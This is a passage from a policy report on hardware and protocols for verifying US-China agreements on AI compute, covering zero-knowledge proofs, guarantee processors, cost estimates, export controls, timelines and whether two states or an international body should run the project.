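An ordinary information barrier measures a secret and then hides it. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge protocol lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector wants to know whether a warhead matches a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. A source sends neutrons through the warhead towards an array of detectors. Let $x_i$ be the average number of neutrons that detector $i$ would count with a genuine warhead. Together, these numbers would reveal the warhead's shape and materials. The host therefore loads each detector in advance with an average of $N-x_i$ counts, where both sides know $N$. A genuine warhead then gives an average total of

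$$(N-x_i)+x_i=N$$

at every detector, so the inspector sees a uniform image. If a fake produces $y_i$ counts instead, the average total is $N+y_i-x_i$, and the differences stand out. The preloaded counts vary randomly in the same way as the neutron counts, so the spread around $N$ doesn't reveal the secret either.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly decides which set measures the reference and which measures the warhead. If the host has loaded one set for a fake, there is a one-in-two chance that the inspector uses it on the reference and sees a mismatch. The chance of cheating undetected in five independent rounds is $1/2^5$, or about 3 per cent.

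The proposed detectors contain tiny drops of liquid that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they can store a count without electronics. In 2016, Philippe and colleagues tested the method on metal cubes in place of warheads.

The loaded detectors still contain the warhead's secret in inverted form, so the host has to guard them until the measurement is over. A slightly misaligned genuine warhead could also produce an image that reveals something about its design. As with any template system, the inspector needs a trustworthy reference item.

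In the Secure Gateway Device, the inspector's processor reads all the traffic, and the host protects its secrets by controlling what comes out. The warhead protocol, by contrast, never gives the inspector's equipment the secret in readable form, provided the warhead is genuine and correctly positioned. This works because neutron counts are additive. No comparably simple physical method is known for an AI computation.

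Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs might do the same job for AI, and Cankaya sees them as a possible replacement for the replay room. The host would prove that a declared model had produced a given answer, and no computer under the inspector's control would handle the model. The main difficulty is the amount of computing they require. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would occupy 30 such chips for about a day, which is affordable. But leading models are much larger, and the problem of reproducing the exact rounding of AI chips inside such a proof is still unsolved.

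### Where each design moves the trust

| Design | What it removes | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated processors | Forgery through a single compromised processor | The comparing part, its enclosure and the shared specification |
| Rival-built enclosures | The need to agree on one enclosure | The host's search for hidden triggers and its control over who can reach the chips |
| Random purchase | Changes aimed at particular units | The maker of the whole product line |
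| Secure Gateway Device | A jointly trusted processor in the tap | Splitters, cabling, physical monitoring and the replay room |
| Zero-knowledge warhead protocol | Electronics that process the secret | The reference item, the warhead's position and the guarding of loaded detectors |

This looks like a good trade for network taps. People can inspect glass and cables more reliably than silicon, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with seals, cameras and escorts. In return, the host must accept foreign sensors and regular inspections for as long as the agreement lasts.

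The problem is harder to avoid in a device that can lock AI chips, because some part of the device must be able to stop them. Duplication could limit the joint work to a small comparing circuit, a switch and the enclosure around them, instead of a complete guarantee processor. Each bloc could still force a stop, so the host would have to decide whether it could accept that.

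## What the parties pay in money, time and secrets

According to Aarne and Petrie, duplicating the guarantee processor raises overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. These are round numbers, and they don't separate the cost of the device's parts from the cost of designing it, supervising its manufacture and inspecting the results.

### A worked budget

Design, masks and a supervised plant are one-off costs. If they total $F$ and the states make $N$ devices, the share per device is $F/N$, which shrinks as production grows. The parts for each device cost roughly the same however many devices the states make. Inspection costs recur every year.

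Suppose an AI chip sells for $40,000, makers ship five million a year, and one security design lasts five years, so the states make 25 million devices. These are rough assumptions about the current market. In the table, only the 5 per cent overhead and the sampling rate of one in 1,000 come from Aarne and Petrie, and the 5 per cent is only an illustration.

| Cost | Total (millions of dollars) | Per device (dollars) | Status |
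|---|---|---|---|
| Design, review and paid attacks | 500, once | 20 | Assumption |
| Ten sets of masks | 20, once | 1 | Assumption |
| Small supervised plant | 3,000, once | 120 | Assumption |
| Guarantee processor, enclosure and fitting | 10,000 a year | 2,000 | Illustrative 5 per cent of an assumed price |
| Devices destroyed at 1 in 1,000 | 210 a year | 42 | Suggested rate, assumed prices |
| Overseers, laboratories and microscopes | 500 a year | 100 | Assumption |

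The total cost is $2,283 per device, or 5.7 per cent of the AI chip's price. Design, masks and plant account for only $141 of that, although the design budget is enough to pay about 300 engineers $400,000 a year for four years.

The sampling cost estimate assumes that examiners destroy 5,000 complete devices a year, including the AI chips. If examiners could remove the AI chips unharmed and sell them, the loss would be only about $10 million a year in security parts. That may not be possible, because the tampering tests could ruin the AI chips.

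If each bloc supplies its own processor, and this doubles the cost of parts, design, masks and plants, the total rises to about $4,430 per device, or 11 per cent. For five million devices a year, the extra cost is $10.7 billion, about three times the one-off cost of the joint design and plant. Even if duplication made joint supervision and inspection unnecessary, the states would save at most $100 per device. Two blocs might still pay the extra because they can't work together.

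This result depends most on the 5 per cent figure, which may be too high. At an assumed $3,000 per wafer, the 25,000 wafers needed for five million large guarantee processors would cost $75 million, or $15 per processor. The other $1,985 of the $2,000 assumed for security parts would have to cover the enclosure, packaging, testing, cooling and the maker's profit. If the security parts cost $500 in total instead, a joint device would add 2 per cent to the price of the chip and a duplicated one 3.6 per cent. The difference between them would then be about $3.2 billion a year.

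Spread over a small fleet of 100,000 devices, the same one-off costs come to about $35,000 per device, nearly the price of the AI chip. They fall below 1 per cent of that price only once the fleet exceeds 8.8 million devices. A pilot project should therefore use an existing plant, or a design such as the Secure Gateway Device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration unit to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with little extra for materials.

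### Attaching devices or replacing the chips

An agreement would also have to deal with the AI chips already in data centres. If there are ten million, replacing them all at $40,000 each would cost $400 billion, before any resale of the old chips. Fitting each one with $2,000 of security parts, plus $1,000 for technicians to open the server and test the result, would cost $30 billion. The number of chips and the cost of labour are assumptions, but retrofitting would still be far cheaper if labour cost several times as much.

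The two options provide different evidence. Baker and colleagues think that security features built into AI chips could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error, because they can record what a chip does from the inside. But these features still have unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing before anyone can rely on the features. External taps and sensors can work with insecure chips, but the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the AI chip. Analyzing the sensor readings would probably also need a separate trusted cluster, which the $30 billion would not cover.

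The states could also wait for owners to replace old chips in the normal course of business, which would cost almost nothing extra. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up an eighth of it after three years. But a host could use the remaining old chips in secret. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that an international body keep a registry of chip plants, relevant chips and data centres, so that nobody could gather unmonitored chips in an unregistered building. Someone would have to visit the registered sites and count the chips.

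### What the engineers have to reveal

To connect a guarantee processor to an AI chip, the processor's designers need to know how the chip exchanges data with its memory and other chips. The chip's maker may regard this as a trade secret. A foundry also has to show examiners its library of standard cells so that they have something to compare their images with. An inspector who visits a data centre to fit a device may learn what locks and alarms the centre has.

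Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered the risks of joint research in four areas and judged verification mechanisms and shared protocols easier for rivals to work on together than shared infrastructure or tests of AI models. But they warned that developing verification hardware could require deep knowledge of existing hardware, which a state may not want to give its rival. Inspections could also expose a data centre's security systems or vulnerabilities in its equipment.

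They reply that some verification devices could be independent of the AI chip's specification. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The treaty fixed the resolution of the cameras and other sensors in advance, and the observed state could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Similarly, a power meter needs only a cable, and a tap on an ordinary network link can follow a published standard.

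The designers of a guarantee processor could hide some of the chip's details behind an agreed interface, but the inspector would then have to trust that nothing important bypassed the interface. A state that wants stronger evidence may have to reveal more about its chips.

Bucknall and colleagues also warned that joint development could let a state insert a "verification backdoor" (a circumvention, in this report's terms) and use it later to feign compliance. An engineer on a joint team knows which parts the other side examines least, which an outside supplier may not know. Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing the hardware and software in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws.

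Public rewards should help against flaws that a good researcher can recognise. They help less against a weakness that depends on a secret number, as in Dual_EC_DRBG, or on an attack known to only one intelligence agency. Joint work adds a second party that could tamper with the device, but that party can also watch the first. A side building alone would have even more opportunities to tamper, so the risk of tampering is not a reason to prefer a device built that way.

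Publishing a design can help a cheating host too. If the host knows that a power meter takes a reading at the start of each minute, it could pause undeclared work for a second at those moments. If the meter takes its readings at unpredictable moments, publishing its circuit does little harm. A host that does undeclared work 1 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection over 500 random readings, provided each reading during that work would expose it.

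The states can therefore publish most of the electronics design and keep secret only what they can change, such as keys and the timing of checks. An enclosure's design is harder to publish, because its weak spots remain until someone replaces the enclosure.

Chinese researchers have also raised the question of secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. The two sides may share an interest in protecting secrets, because each would host checks at its own facilities.

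### Working under export controls

Export controls and sanctions limit how freely American and Chinese engineers can exchange chip designs. Bucknall and colleagues explain that researchers may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software. Network taps and guarantee processors both use cryptography. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. China has its own export control law.

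Published information is generally exempt from American export rules, which gives the states a legal reason to design in the open. Using an older manufacturing process would also help, because since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at plants in China. A 45-nanometre process is too old to fall under that rule, although separate blacklists cover many Chinese chip companies. Work that involves the inside of a current AI chip would be the hardest to license.

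Test equipment is another problem. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). A joint test rack of H200s would therefore give Chinese engineers only chips that China can already buy. But Bessent also said there had been few Chinese orders, as China tries to develop its own chips. If it succeeds, a treaty would also need devices for Chinese AI chips, and Chinese companies would have their own designs to protect.

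Moving the project to a third country no longer avoids the American rules. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts companies based in the United States. A neutral laboratory in Singapore might need an American licence for its test rack, and perhaps another before engineers in Beijing could log in to it.

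Governments can write exceptions to their own export controls, so once they had signed an agreement, the controls would probably delay the work by only months. Before an agreement, the controls are a bigger obstacle, because university researchers and small companies can't write exceptions and may not want to risk a violation.

Verification might eventually replace some of the controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more. The extra revenue would offset part of the budget above. However, Chinese authorities readily suspect monitoring functions in American chips, as the dispute over the H20 showed, so buyers might want a say in the design first.

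### How long it would take

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect most of the mechanisms they reviewed to need years of research and development. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects that states must start early. They are more optimistic about one kind of guarantee processor, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then attach to existing chips. That estimate doesn't include the time two hostile governments would need to agree that they trust the processor.

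International projects often run late. Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER as an example of rivals sharing a cost that none wanted to bear alone. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor whose members include China, Russia and the United States, and it is nine years behind schedule. A guarantee processor is much smaller than a fusion reactor, but one or two new generations of AI chips could appear during a delay of even three years.

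Delay adds costs that don't appear in research budgets. In the example above, each year of delay in finishing the device adds five million AI chips that technicians must fit later. The extra labour would cost $5 billion. If the chips could not be retrofitted, replacing that year's production would cost $200 billion. Spending $100 million a year on research to finish the device sooner would be cheap by comparison, even with only a modest chance of success.

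States that need an agreement before the hardware is ready can start by relying on people. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if hosts let them in, and that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Without the hardware, the host has to let foreigners see more of its buildings and question its employees.

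Some simple devices could also help in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on how fast data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 AI chips. The chips keep their fast connections to each other, but their outside connection is too slow to share the work of training a large model with other groups. It is still fast enough to deliver answers to customers.

A connection fast enough to carry a group's output would be too slow for groups to train a large model together. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes four bytes, the whole group needs roughly one megabyte per second. Training a trillion-parameter model together might require groups to exchange about two terabytes of updates at a time, and each exchange would take 23 days over the same connection.

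A limit on cable speed requires much less trust than a guarantee processor, because both sides can measure the speed with their own equipment. It is also cruder and suits only data centres that the host has declared for serving customers. Better training methods could weaken it. For example, if a cheat could compress the training updates a hundredfold, one exchange would take less than six hours.

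### Research and diplomacy by late 2026

Several groups are building or funding parts of this technology. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned Aarne and Petrie's work on guarantee processors. Amodo is developing packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping alongside its pilot on H200 chips, and Lucid Computing's test site uses H100 servers. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo builds such tools and stands to benefit if the government agrees.

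The verification field is tiny and short of both talent and money, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which Cankaya wrote after a workshop for people in the field. Baker and colleagues list research funding, pilot programmes and organised attacks on prototypes among the open challenges, and name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the American defence research agency DARPA as possible funders. Cankaya also found that a Chinese research community working on verification for treaties was "essentially nonexistent". If so, China would have few specialists to send to a joint design team and might reasonably fear that the other side's engineers would dominate it.

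On 24 November 2026, twelve American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn goals for governing AI into specific claims that states can check. It divides the methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could advance research on verification that both trust. The researchers also say that practical arrangements need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper shows that researchers from the two countries can work on the subject together, but it doesn't commit either government to build anything.

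The governments have not gone as far. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing presented a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington initially issued no matching statement. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that both governments confirmed the dialogue in September and that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The two announcements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise talks about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither quoted text mentions verification.

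Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to discuss how to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect technological cooperation. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other country. Notification requires no shared hardware, since each government would pass on its own information. It could still give officials some practice in deciding what they can safely reveal.

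Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how it would work. Building hardware to verify an agreement requires a much more precise commitment.

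The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible at present, and proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress separately. For verification hardware, this could mean that each state builds prototypes, attacks them and publishes what it learns. That would save time later and raise few problems with export controls. But each state would have controlled its own design alone, so the other would still have to review that design or start a new one.

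### Two states or an international body

If the United States and China decided to build the hardware, they could run the project themselves or hand it to an international body. The choice affects who learns the secrets and who has a vote.

| Party | Project run by the two states | Project run by an international body |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reveals hardware secrets to one rival, and keeps half of the control | Shares control with many states, some of them friendly to China |
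| China | Has an equal vote, although most of the existing technology is American or from US allies | Can look for support from other members, but must admit inspectors from more countries |
| Other states with AI data centres | Must accept a device they had no part in designing, or stay outside | Can question the design and send inspectors |
| Chip companies | Open their files to one foreign government | Open their files to staff from many countries |

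A project with two members can move faster, because fewer governments have to approve each decision, and it exposes secrets to fewer people. If each person with access has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18 per cent with 200 people and 63 per cent with 1,000. An international body can reduce this risk by giving most of its staff access to test results only.

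A project with only two members can easily deadlock, and nobody else can tell whether an accusation is fair. An international laboratory could examine a disputed device and publish its finding. The losing side might reject the finding, but other governments could use it to decide whether to impose sanctions. States outside the project would also worry less that the two powers had agreed on a backdoor into everyone else's chips.

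The US and Chinese governments disagree about how much power bodies such as the United Nations should have. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds differences over the role of these bodies in the two governments' policy statements. China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI in July 2025. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported from the Shenzhen summit. A bilateral project therefore looks easier for Washington to accept in 2026 than a multilateral one.

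Brazil and Argentina offer a precedent for combining the two. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear facilities. The two countries and ABACC also signed an agreement with the IAEA, which conducts its own inspections and shares some equipment with ABACC. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so they had less to hide from the IAEA than the United States and China would have from an AI inspectorate.

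For AI hardware, the two powers could similarly design the device and hold the firmware keys, while an international body tested random samples and kept the registry of chips. In the worked budget, the samples and inspections cost $710 million a year. That would make the new body expensive by the standards of international organisations, since the IAEA's entire regular budget is somewhat more than €400 million. If the body charged per chip, the fee would be $142, and the countries that bought the most AI chips would pay most of the bill.
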